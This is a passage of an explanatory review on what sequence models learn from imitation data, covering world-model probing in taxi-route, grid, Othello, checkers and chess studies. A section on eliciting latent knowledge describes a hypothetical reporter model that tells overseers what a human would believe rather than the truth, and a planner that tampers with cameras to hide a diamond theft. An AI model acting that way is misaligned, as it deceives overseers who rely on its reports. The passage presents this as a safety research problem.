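Once the model tracks what the expert believes, knowing the true state does not improve its predictions of what the expert does. The true state becomes useful if the record also includes whether the door opened, because the model must then predict that too. The expert tries the door half the time, and one in ten of those attempts fails, so knowing the true state reduces the prediction loss by 0.234 bits per choice.

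### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem that matters for AI safety. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, and the predictor's activations could contain evidence of the tampering that a person watching the footage would miss.

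One might train a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. A reporter could fit those answers as a direct translator, which reads out what the predictor represents about the diamond, or as a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. The two agree wherever the person is right, but disagree when the diamond has been stolen and the camera doctored to hide the theft.

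One reason to expect the human simulator is that if people gave some wrong answers during training, the translator incurs loss on each of them and the simulator doesn't. Another is that a model of how people interpret video could be much simpler than a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The predictor may describe the world in terms that resemble no human concept, and *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, identifies this mapping as the core difficulty. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the worry to language models. If people reward the answers they believe, and they are right about every training question, then training doesn't favor the truth over the questioner's belief.

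Because the simulator's answers depend only on the visible footage, one proposed remedy is to reward reporters in training if their answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answer as if that world were real. Its answers would respond to the internal state but still not report the truth.

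A better but still partial reply is that beliefs usually have causes in the world. Suppose the record leaves out the sign but shows somebody turning the key. The model cannot predict when the expert will be mistaken, so it predicts best by tracking the lock and allowing for errors 10% of the time. It would then represent the truth because the expert is mostly right. If the errors are predictable, representing the expert's belief as well would improve the model's predictions, and it might compute that belief from the truth or directly from other clues.

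ARC's scenario also assumes that the predictor represents the truth, at least where sensors will later reveal it. The risk is that the reporter outputs something else. A model trained only on people's actions or statements may be less likely to represent the truth in the first place, because its data may contain no independent check on what those people believed.

### Probing for each kind of variable

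In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) ran an early direct test of these categories on language models. They argue that Othello is a poor setting for such a test because the set of legal moves determines most of the board. A model that keeps only what it needs to predict legal moves would therefore look much like one that keeps the whole position.

They therefore designed a task, RePlace, in which the merging rules give different lists of variables. A text describes a row of containers, the objects in each, the agent's location and a desired arrangement. The model must write the moves, grabs and puts that produce that arrangement, with a small penalty for each action. To predict how the world will change, a model needs the location of every object. To know the value of each action, it needs the agent's location, what is within reach or in hand, the next object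 to handle and the containers still to visit. To choose the best action, it needs only the next object and where that object is.

The researchers fine-tuned several open models on 10,000 examples of optimal behaviour and compared them with models that had only two worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 3% to 88%. They then trained two-layer probes on the activations from which the model predicts its next action. In the scores below, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect recovery.

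| Variable | Coarsest rule that requires it | Two examples in prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | Optimal action | 17.5 | 91.7 |
| Which object to handle next | Optimal action | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| Agent's location | Action values | 16.8 | 97.5 |
| Objects within reach | Action values | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| Containers still to visit | Action values | 0.0 | 58.7 |
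| Objects in the agent's hands | Action values | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Current location of every object | Dynamics and rewards | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Names of the containers | None | 21.1 | 18.0 |

Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the variables that matter for the goal, with the clear exception of the objects in the agent's hands. In another version of the task, the agent had to paint objects, so their colours mattered. The score for whether a nearby object still lacked a given colour rose from 0 to 37.7, while the score for the colours themselves reached only 1.9. A Phi-3 model that solved 19% of the tasks without fine-tuning showed the same pattern more weakly.

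The low score for object locations shows only that they were missing from the activations that produce the next action. When Li, Cao and Cheung probed the activations at the words naming the objects, they recovered the locations with a score of 95.7. The prompt states where everything starts, and a transformer can look back at it when needed. The study didn't edit any activations, so it shows what a probe can decode rather than what the model uses.

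The training data is the larger limitation in separating goals from imitation. The recorded actor was optimal, so a variable that determined the best action also determined the recorded one. A follow-up came closer to separating the two by adding random legal moves to the demonstrations. In Llama 3, the average score fell from 73.0 to 63.3 for variables that action values require, and from 30.6 to 27.4 for those that dynamics require. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that random exploration does not produce a more general picture of the world. But in RePlace, the legality of a move depends only on the agent's location, the objects within reach and the objects in hand. Tracking distant objects therefore does not help a model predict random legal moves, and the result is little evidence about worlds where legality depends on more than this.

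In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) judge how well a language model tracks a chess position by looking at the legal moves that its state allows. This method tests world variables without using a probe or evaluating whether any move is good.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the task instead, using learned programs to compress an agent's interaction history into a short list of fields. For a household task of finding and moving an object, the program kept the agent's location, the places already searched, the target location, what the agent was carrying and the phase of the task. For a science task about classification, it kept entities and their locations, which is closer to a model of the world. Hiding a group of fields significantly lowered success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage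 points. Because the fields are part of an explicit program, this result concerns what an agent needs, not what a network learns to represent by itself.

### When imitation and the goal coincide

For some actors, "goal-relevant or merely imitative" is a false choice. A common model of imperfect decisions assumes that people take each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*\*(*s*, *a*)/τ), where a larger τ means more mistakes. Comparing two actions then gives

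log π(*a* | *s*) − log π(*a*′ | *s*) = [*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*′)] / τ

If such an actor behaves the same way in two states, its action values in those states can differ only by a constant shared by all actions. Any variable that changes how much better one action is than another therefore affects the actor's behaviour, and a perfect imitator has to track it. With τ = 0.1, this actor tries the door 50% of the time when it is open and 27% when it is locked, so tracking the lock saves the imitator about 0.041 bits per choice. It saves 0 bits when the imitator copies the flawless person, who always takes the window.

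The gain can still be too small to matter in practice. An actor of this kind would occasionally drive towards an open stairwell, but if a mistake is serious enough, it may not occur even once in a million records. The model can then learn little more about the barrier than it could from the experts who never went near it.

The choice makes a difference when the source is wrong in predictable ways, has a different goal, or never faces the decisions that the learner will face. More data of the same kind won't remove that difference. In the example of the expert who trusts the sign, training would favor learning the true state of the lock if the data recorded whether the door opened or included the actions of someone who checks the lock.

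## Coverage: wandering routes against shortest routes

The records of the warehouse drivers, who never went near the stairwell, had low coverage, which means that the trajectories visited only a small part of the space of states and actions. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures coverage by counting the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset *D* and dividing by the count for a reference dataset *R* from the same environment:

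coverage(*D*) = *u*(*D*) / *u*(*R*)

Both datasets are the same size, so the ratio measures coverage separately from the amount of data. Repeating one ten-turn taxi route 1,000 times produces 10,000 recorded turns but only ten distinct pairs of intersection and turn. A hundred ten-turn rides along different streets contain up to 1,000 distinct pairs in a tenth of the data. Coverage also differs from density, which is the amount of data around the states a good policy would visit. In the scheduling problems of *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), the densest dataset had about half as many distinct pairs as a dataset of random solutions.

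Random actions don't guarantee high coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy tries many actions, but only in the states it can reach. Suppose a driver starts at one end of an avenue with 100 intersections and keeps moving one intersection forward or back at random. Reaching the other end takes about 9,800 moves on average, while driving straight there takes 99. Coverage also depends on the environment. In an example from *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that never opens doors explores many rooms if the doors are already open and only one if they are closed. Starting the random driver in many different places partly avoids the problem.

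### Three ways to drive through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a set of taxi routes that several later studies have used. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A recorded ride lists the origin, the destination, the direction of each move and an end token, but not the intersections along the way. The researchers made three training sets from this map.

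| Training set | Choice of routes | Rides | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides | 2.9 million | 120 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, under 50 random patterns of traffic delay | 31 million | 1.7 billion |
| Random walks | Random starting point, then a random route of random length | 91 million | 4.7 billion |

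For a random walk, the "destination" is simply the place where the walk ended.

The map has a positive predictive gain in all three sets, but other information can replace it more easily in some sets than in others. If a random walker at the median intersection takes either of its two exits with equal probability, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit per move, and a model reaches it only by knowing which two of the eight directions are open. On a shortest path, the map and the destination together determine nearly every move, so a model that could plan on the map would have a loss close to 0. But a rule such as "keep heading towards the destination" probably predicts most of those moves too. That rule is much less useful for predicting a random walker.

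Vafa and colleagues trained an 89-million-parameter transformer on the shortest paths and two 1.5-billion-parameter transformers on the other sets. All three did very well on the usual tests. For new pairs of origin and destination, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The next move they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

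### Compression and distinction

The researchers then devised two stricter tests that look more than one move ahead. The compression test is a strict version of the comparison between two move orders that end in the same position. For example, two rides with the same destination reach the same corner, one by moving E, N and the other by moving N, E. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first ride, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any of those moves has a probability of 1% or less after the second ride.

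The distinction test takes two rides that lead to different states and checks whether the model can tell which continuations are legal after one but not the other. For example, in the version of Connect Four played until the board is full, suppose column 3 has two free places on one board and three on the other. Both boards allow two more moves in that column. The shortest sequence that separates them is 3, 3, 3, which is legal only on the second board.

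Let *D* be the set of continuations that are legal in the first state but not in the second. Let *B* be the members of *D* that separate the states only at their last move. The same definitions applied to what the model allows give *D*ₘ and *B*ₘ. Then

recall = |*B* ∩ *D*ₘ| / |*B*|

precision = |*B*ₘ ∩ *D*| / |*B*ₘ|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model detects, and precision is the share of differences detected by the model that are real. A model that always gives each Connect Four column a probability of 1/7 has a recall of 0, because it allows every move on every board. It would pass every compression test for the same reason, so the recall and compression tests are both needed.

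In a third test, the researchers forced detours. As the model generated a ride, they sometimes replaced its chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, but always left a way to reach the destination.

| Training set | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 10% forced moves | Valid rides, 75% forced moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
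| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk model was clearly the best, and the same pattern appeared in Othello, where a model trained on random games outscored one trained on championship games. The absolute scores are less informative because they depend on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score was 0.16. With a threshold of one in a million, it was 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. The comparison also probably favours the random-walk model, because the test rides were random walks too.

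Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections, had the model generate a ride for each, and added a new street only when a ride could not follow the real ones. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct rides produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not seem to explain the model's mistakes. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

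### An accurate map behind the illegal moves

That conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues, who traced its illegal moves to interference, showed that the network contained the map. They averaged the activations at each intersection over many rides and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then located the taxi on a new ride by finding the direction that best matched the network's activations. For 99.6% of the intersections, this method identified the correct one at least 90% of the time.

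They tested whether the model used these codes by changing the taxi's location in the model's activations. They subtracted the direction for the current intersection, added the direction for another intersection one move from the destination, and checked which move the model predicted next. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model usually predicted the move that reached the destination from the new location. They also trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move that way would lead to. At intersections left out of their training, the probes picked the correct next intersection from 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time.

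The model keeps a running estimate of the location instead of recomputing it from the whole list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the location codes stored at earlier points lowered the accuracy of reading the current location from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the codes for the earlier moves lowered it only to 99.0%.

The illegal moves come from a gap in coverage. The random walks visited Manhattan's intersections thoroughly, but not the combinations of intersection, destination and number of moves already made. A random walker rarely gets far, so the training rides typically start only nine moves from their destination, while the start and destination pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. The model reproduces the wandering in its training data, so on these longer rides it is sometimes still far from the destination after many moves. Situations at least 60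 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the situations on the generated rides, but they account for 57% of the illegal moves.

Interference between the location codes does the most damage in those situations. Removing it while keeping the true signal lowered the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error. When Beckmann and colleagues instead added the correct location code after every move, the share of generated rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed, so unreliable location tracking may not be the only problem.

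Despite its design, the compression score doesn't reliably show whether a network has located two routes at the same intersection. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes, the network located both routes at the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, when the continuations took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. Moving the destination further away while keeping the two routes fixed lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. A bad model can also score fairly high, because it may give both routes the same wrong continuations. One network scored 0.404 very early in training, when only 1.8% of its generated rides stayed on real streets.

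The re-analysis does not change the practical warning that a model can have nearly perfect next-move accuracy and still make illegal moves on long rides and after detours, as this one does. Vafa and colleagues use a strict definition that requires the right set of legal moves after every possible route, and by that definition the model has not recovered the rules of the street network. Their doubts about the other two models have held up better than their doubts about this one.

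### What the shortest routes taught

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three models. They located intersections on held-out rides from each model's own training set, so the random-walk model did not have the advantage of familiar test rides.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections located correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
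| Intersections where editing the location usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with a fully readable set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The goal compass is the only part that all three models learned well. It represents the direction from the taxi to its destination as an angle in a two-dimensional plane of the activations. The researchers found it by sorting situations into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and comparing each group's average activations. Setting the angle by hand makes the taxi travel in the chosen direction. The error in the table is the difference between the chosen direction and the direction the taxi went. Random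 directions would give an error of about 90°.

In the random-walk model, the map determines which moves are possible, and the compass favours the ones that lead towards the destination. Deleting the compass left at least 99.5% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The model also learns the compass because each training record names the place where the walk ended, and the last moves have to approach it.

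The models trained on purposeful routes therefore learned the direction of the goal but not a reliable map. This fits their predictive gains, since most moves on a shortest path depend on where the destination lies, and a model that already knows the direction may predict little better by also representing every intersection. Both the direction and the streets matter for reaching the goal, but the importance of the streets becomes obvious only when something pushes the taxi off its usual route. The models trained on purposeful drivers can then no longer reach the destination, even though those drivers always did.

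The shortest-path model still contains traces of its location that a probe can learn to combine. The original linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time. In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a trained probe, against 53.9% from averaged activations. But the shortest-path model uses this information much less consistently than the random-walk model does. Edits along the probe's directions produced the expected move in only 20.5% of cases, and edits along the averaged directions did so in 35.5%.

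### Does the amount of data explain the difference?

The three training sets differ in size as well as in the kind of driving. The random walks contain about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and the shortest-path model is much smaller than the other two. Comparing the random-walk and shortest-path models therefore can't show that wandering caused the difference in their results.

The model trained on noisy shortest paths allows a fairer comparison with the large random-walk model. It has the same architecture and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it was trained on its data five times instead of once. It still located only 17% of the intersections reliably, though it had fewer distinct tokens to learn from.

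A smaller random-walk model helps to separate these explanations. Beckmann and colleagues trained it themselves and measured it at twelve points during training. Each training step used about 65,000 tokens, so after 10,000 steps it had processed roughly 655 million, well below the 1.7 billion distinct tokens in the noisy shortest paths. By then, the model could already reliably locate 71% of the intersections. The amount of data therefore can't explain most of the gap between models trained on noisy shortest paths and those trained on random walks.

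The case is weaker for the shortest-path model. After 1,500 steps, or about 98 million tokens, the same random-walk model reliably located only 9% of the intersections. The shortest-path model's dataset of 120 million tokens may be too small to teach precise locations, although the model could train on it repeatedly.

Model size explains less. This deep, narrow random-walk model has about as many weights as the shortest-path model, roughly 85 million excluding token embeddings. By the end of training, it reliably located 99.6% of the intersections.

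The small model's training history is also evidence against the purposeful models being merely undertrained. The small model learned the legal moves and the compass before it learned precise locations. When its steering error had fallen to 24.6°, similar to that of the purposeful models, one could already read the full set of legal moves for 87% of the intersections, compared with 18% and 22% for the two purposeful models. They seem to have learned something different, not just the first part of what the random-walk model learned.

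Longer training makes a network that already has the map more reliable. Teoh and colleagues trained models of the same narrow design on the random walks for six passes instead of one. In a re-analysis by Beckmann and colleagues, the version trained with ordinary next-token prediction located the taxi wrongly on 0.56% of moves in long rides, compared with 1.52% for the much larger one-pass model. It succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, up from 63.1%. The version also trained to predict its own next activations located the taxi wrongly on only 0.24% of moves, so the objective probably matters too. The effect on compression is less clear. Teoh and colleagues report a score of 0.65 for the ordinary version, but Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52, no better than the large model.

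These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of random turning, because the random walks began at intersections sampled uniformly from the whole map, while the purposeful rides began where real passengers got into taxis. Uniform starting points could explain some of the random walks' advantage, especially at intersections that taxis rarely visit. Training a model on shortest paths between uniformly sampled pairs of intersections, in the same quantity as the random walks, would show how much the starting points contribute.

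### Learning a new map each time

The taxi models can memorise one city, but in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) the map changes with every sequence. Each example uses a 4×4 grid whose squares have random two-letter names, so the model must work out the layout from the walk it has just seen. The researchers trained three models of the same size on a million grids each.

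The foraging model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps, predicting both the directions and the names of the squares. A second model read a walk that visited every square exactly once, then had to give the shortest path between two squares. The researchers made a third, hybrid model by further training a copy of the second to find shortest paths after reading random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

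By layer 8 of the foraging model's 12 layers, a linear probe could read each square's row and column from the activations with an *R*² of 0.93, and the directions for the two coordinates were nearly at right angles. The researchers also tested the model on loops, such as north, west, south and east, where it has to name the square the walker started from. They set the activations for all the earlier direction words to zero at one layer and let the later layers run. For loops of at least four steps, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, because by then the network had combined the moves into a location.

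Neither shortest-path model showed such a transition. Their accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers erased the directions at later layers, so some of the computation still depended on the original words all the way through. The second model was perfect on its own task but reached only 3.6% on paths across a 5×5 grid, which require four moves in a straight line. The hybrid reached 78% on those paths. Further training made it much more flexible, but it still depended on the direction words in the same way as the model it came from.

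The hybrid is doubtful evidence that a model keeps its first algorithm even after it gets better data. The loss for both shortest-path models covered only the path they produced, so the hybrid never had to predict the random walks in its input. The foraging model had to predict every step, including the name of the next square. These names are observations, so its loss contained the environment's terms as well as the walker's. That difference alone might explain why the foraging model formed coordinates.

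The comparison has other weaknesses. The foraging model went through its data twice and the second model 12 times, with walks of very different lengths. The erasure experiment also tested the foraging model on completing loops and the others on planning paths. Baumgartner and colleagues show convincingly that predicting random walks can produce a map, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wandering from that of the scoring. Training a foraging model on shortest paths and scoring it on every token would help to settle this, as would training a hybrid that had to predict its random walks.

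### Places with the same exits

Random walks encourage a model to group intersections that have the same exits. A random walker behaves the same way at each of them, so the model could merge them and still predict the next move equally well. This is the previous section's rule for imitation-relevant variables, applied one step ahead. Distinguishing the intersections helps only in predicting later moves.

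Both kinds of network group locations by the moves available there. The intersections on the Manhattan map have 104 possible sets of legal moves, and in the large random-walk model, 91% of the intersection codes are closer to the average code for their own set than to the average for any other set. The foraging model's middle layers separate the grid's squares by coordinates, but its last two layers group them by available directions into corners, edges and centre squares.

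In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat this grouping as a sign that a network has not learned its world properly. In one of their test worlds, a walker on a line of five positions randomly moves left, moves right or stays. The three middle positions have the same legal moves. After training networks to predict the walks, they gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured how well the networks' answers separated different positions.

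On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.71 for pairs of positions with different legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with the same legal moves. In Othello, the scores were 0.63 and 0.46. All five types of network in the study scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still had the correct legal moves.

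The Manhattan results suggest a less pessimistic interpretation. The network there groups intersections that have the same exits, but it also has separate codes for nearly every intersection. The grouping makes mistakes less harmful, because if interference makes the network confuse two places with the same exits, its next move is still legal, and it can often correct its location a few moves later. The small random-walk model also formed the groups first and separated their members afterwards. After 10,000 steps, 98% of the codes were closest to their own group's average, and this fell to 89% by the end of training as individual intersections became easier to tell apart.

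A network could therefore have separate codes for two places and still treat them as the same when it has only 100 labelled examples, because the codes are similar. The fine-tuning test shows which differences a network relies on when it has little new evidence, but it doesn't show that the finer differences are missing.

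## Quality of play: random games against expert games

The quality of a set of trajectories is how well the behaviour policy does at its task. In a two-player game, the average result is a poor measure of this because one player's win is the other's loss. A better measure is the value that each recorded move gives up compared with the best move in the same position:

value given up = max *Q*\*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)

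The maximum is over the legal moves *a*′. Perfect players give up nothing, and players who choose legal moves at random give up a lot.

Better play usually means lower coverage, because good players consider only a few of the legal moves in each position, and their games reach only the positions those moves lead to. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess study, almost every move consists of two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. A model trained on ten million random games had a loss of about 2.5 bits per token on new random games, while a model trained on 16 million human games had a loss of about 1.1 bits per token on new human games. The random moves were therefore about as hard to predict as a choice among 33 equally likely options, and the human moves as a choice among five. Random games also have gaps, since twenty sensible opening moves in a row almost never happen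 by chance.

### Illegal moves and moves that nobody plays

Suppose a player chooses uniformly from the set *L*(*s*) of legal moves in position *s*. Then

π(*a* | *s*) = 1/|*L*(*s*)| if *a* is legal, and 0 otherwise

With enough random games, every legal move turns up and no illegal move does, so the move frequencies determine the rules. In expert games, blunders and illegal moves both have a frequency of about 0, so the frequencies no longer distinguish them. A commenter on *large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post about Othello-GPT, points out that no number of top-level games can rule out a version of Othello in which one particular bad move is illegal in one particular position. Another commenter notes that a chess pawn that reaches the last row can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, but strong players nearly always choose the queen. This commenter predicts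 that a learner would need far more than 1,000 grandmaster games to work out the full rule.

The prediction loss also doesn't separate illegal moves from bad legal moves when a model is trained on expert games. Giving a total probability of ε to moves that the recorded player never makes raises the model's loss by −log₂(1 − ε) bits per move, or about 0.015 bits when ε is 1%. In random games, only illegal moves raise the loss in this way, but in expert games bad legal moves do too.

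A learner that prefers simple rules could still infer the correct rules from expert games. According to one post, a person could probably infer the rules of Othello from about a thousand expert games, because the real rules are simpler than a version with an arbitrary exception. A commenter replies that this sense of simplicity is not innate in either people or transformers.

The argument also doesn't directly imply that the model will make illegal moves. A model that mistakes blunders for illegal moves will avoid both, so it will play legally. Illegal moves should start to appear when someone else blunders and the game reaches a position that is rare in expert games.

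### The two Othello models

Li and colleagues trained one network on championship games and another of the same size on random games. Vafa and colleagues later ran their compression, distinction and detour tests on both networks. The detour test sometimes replaces the model's choice with a random legal move.

| Measurement | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Games collected | about 140,000 | 20 million |
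| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Tiles misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no forced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 10% forced moves | 5% | 97% |
| Valid games, 50% forced moves | 1% | 99% |

The model trained on championship games learned a lot about the board. For comparison, an untrained network's top prediction is illegal 93% of the time, and the best probe of its activations gets about a quarter of the tiles wrong. But the model trained on random games does better than the championship model on every measure where the two differ.

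Some of these measures are unfair to a model of expert play. Even a model that predicted champions' moves perfectly would score badly on recall, because it would give many legal moves a probability below the 1% threshold. Vafa and colleagues also took the test positions from random games, which the championship model was not trained on. The detour result is harder to excuse because the model has to find only one legal move at each turn. It plays legally throughout when left alone, but almost never finishes a legal game when a random move replaces one in ten of its own, as expected from the argument about unusual moves.

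Most of what researchers have since learned about Othello-GPT concerns the model trained on random games. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) introduced a linear probe that classifies tiles as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with up to 99.6% accuracy. Edits along the probe's directions work about as well as the original gradient method, leaving an average of 0.10 errors compared with 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear code, with 99.5% accuracy, and shows that the board can be read even from a single-layer network. In 2025, other researchers repeated the Othello experiment with several language models and found that these models could also learn the board's layout from many games.

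Nanda and colleagues didn't apply their probe to the championship model, so some of that model's apparent weakness could come from the labels "black" and "white". The labels are unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the nonlinear probes used the same labels for both models and still found a large gap between them.

Even a network trained on random games doesn't always rely on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one from which a probe can read every tile. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, because few empty tiles remain and a growing share of them are legal moves. The network's representation of the board still affects its predictions, since editing it in late positions left an average of only 0.11 errors.

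### Quality or quantity?

Li and colleagues trained on 80% of their championship games, about 112,000 games. The random set was nearly 180 times as large, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage came from the kind of games or from their number. *Large language models learn to represent the world* first suggested that the championship network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy, but later gave the amount of data as the more likely cause. It also notes that Li and colleagues didn't train a network on a random set as small as the championship set.

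In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) studied an even larger imbalance, with 22,607 human checkers games and 16 million random ones, but got the opposite result for legal moves. Their models predict the game record one character at a time. The eight-layer model trained on human games produced 100 legal games out of 100, with 4,808 legal moves in total, while the one trained on random games produced only around a hundred legal moves. Yet linear probes recovered the board about equally well from both, with a best accuracy of 86.6% for the human-trained model and 87.2% for the random-trained one, compared with 75.7% for an untrained network.

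The human-trained model's perfect record may be largely due to repetition. Training ran for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences each, so the model saw each human game roughly 2,700 times, while the model trained on random games saw each of its games about four times. The human-trained model could therefore have memorized games, and Joshi and colleagues don't report whether the games it generated were new. The other model's failure is odd, since its training games were all legal and its activations contained as much information about the board. The failure looks more like a training problem than a general effect of random play, and Joshi and colleagues note that training on random games was less stable.

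### Chess with equal numbers of games

The chess study by Balogh and Jelasity includes the comparison that was missing for Othello. They trained transformers with 86 million parameters on six datasets. Three contain random games (500,000, two million and ten million), and one contains 500,000 high-quality games, mostly between people. Another has eight million games in which Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, plays white against programs of varying strength. The last has 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They trained four models with different objectives on each dataset. The table shows results for ordinary next-token prediction.

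In each test, the game starts with ten moves from the model's own training set. An opponent then plays random legal moves as white, and the model plays its most likely move as black. The model fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

| Training games | Legal moves on ordinary test games | Games failed | Games failed by an illegal move | Average length in moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 moves |
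|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 60.9% | 79 | 7.7 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 72.4% | 65 | 11.1 |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 107 | 0.9 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 52 | 2.3 |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 50 | 1.0 |

Tested on ordinary games from the same source as their training data, the two models trained on 500,000 games each chose legal moves equally often. So did the models trained on the largest random and human sets. The number of training games mattered much more than their quality, since moving from 500,000 to ten million random games cut the share of illegal moves from 3.66% to 0.14%. Quantity probably also explains much of the gap between 5.17% and 0.01% in Othello, although the two games may differ.

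Total failure rates against a random opponent point the opposite way from the Othello results. The expert-trained model failed less often than the random-trained model of equal size, and the model trained on the large human set failed far less often than any model trained on random games. The gap was wider against the strongest opponent, an adversary that tries to provoke illegal replies. Against it, the largest random-trained model failed in 97.2% of games and the human-trained model in just under 39%. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with LLaMA, a different transformer design, these two models failed against a random opponent in 70.3% and 22.9% of games, respectively.

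These totals include several kinds of failure. The largest random-trained model wrongly predicted the end of the game in 16.4% of games, compared with 2.4% for the human-trained model. But the human-trained model correctly placed the end of only 31% of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, compared with 68% for the random-trained model. Most human games on Lichess end early, usually by resignation, and the move list doesn't distinguish resignations from other endings.

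Counting only illegal moves reverses the result at 500,000 games, and the expert-trained model does worse. At the largest sizes, the random-trained model still fails more often, but its games last twice as long, giving it about twice as many chances to fail. This is probably because the human-trained model beats random opponents quickly, while the random-trained model learned from moves that weren't chosen to win. The last column of the table adjusts for game length by dividing the share of games lost to an illegal move by the average length. By this measure, random games are better training data than expert games at equal size, and the largest random and human sets are about equal.

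This calculation is only a rough guide because the published breakdown of failures is incomplete. For the largest random set, illegal moves and wrongly predicted endings account for only 25.7 of the 67.3 percentage points of failures. Some of the rest may occur because the models fail past the 150-move limit of the training data. If the rest were mostly illegal moves, the random-trained model would again be clearly worse.

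### Openings that the model has not seen

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model trained on human games stays close to the positions in its training data, and they don't think it has learned the rules better. Because it predicts good moves, it gives high probability to only a few options, and these tend to lead back to positions like those it was trained on.

To test this, they started games with random legal moves instead of moves from the training set.

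| Opening | Failed against a random opponent | Failed against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from human games | 10.7% | just under 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The human-trained model clearly gets worse as the opening becomes stranger. But the openings also get longer, and a longer history could make the position harder to track even if every move were ordinary. Starting some games with 60 moves from human games would separate the two effects.

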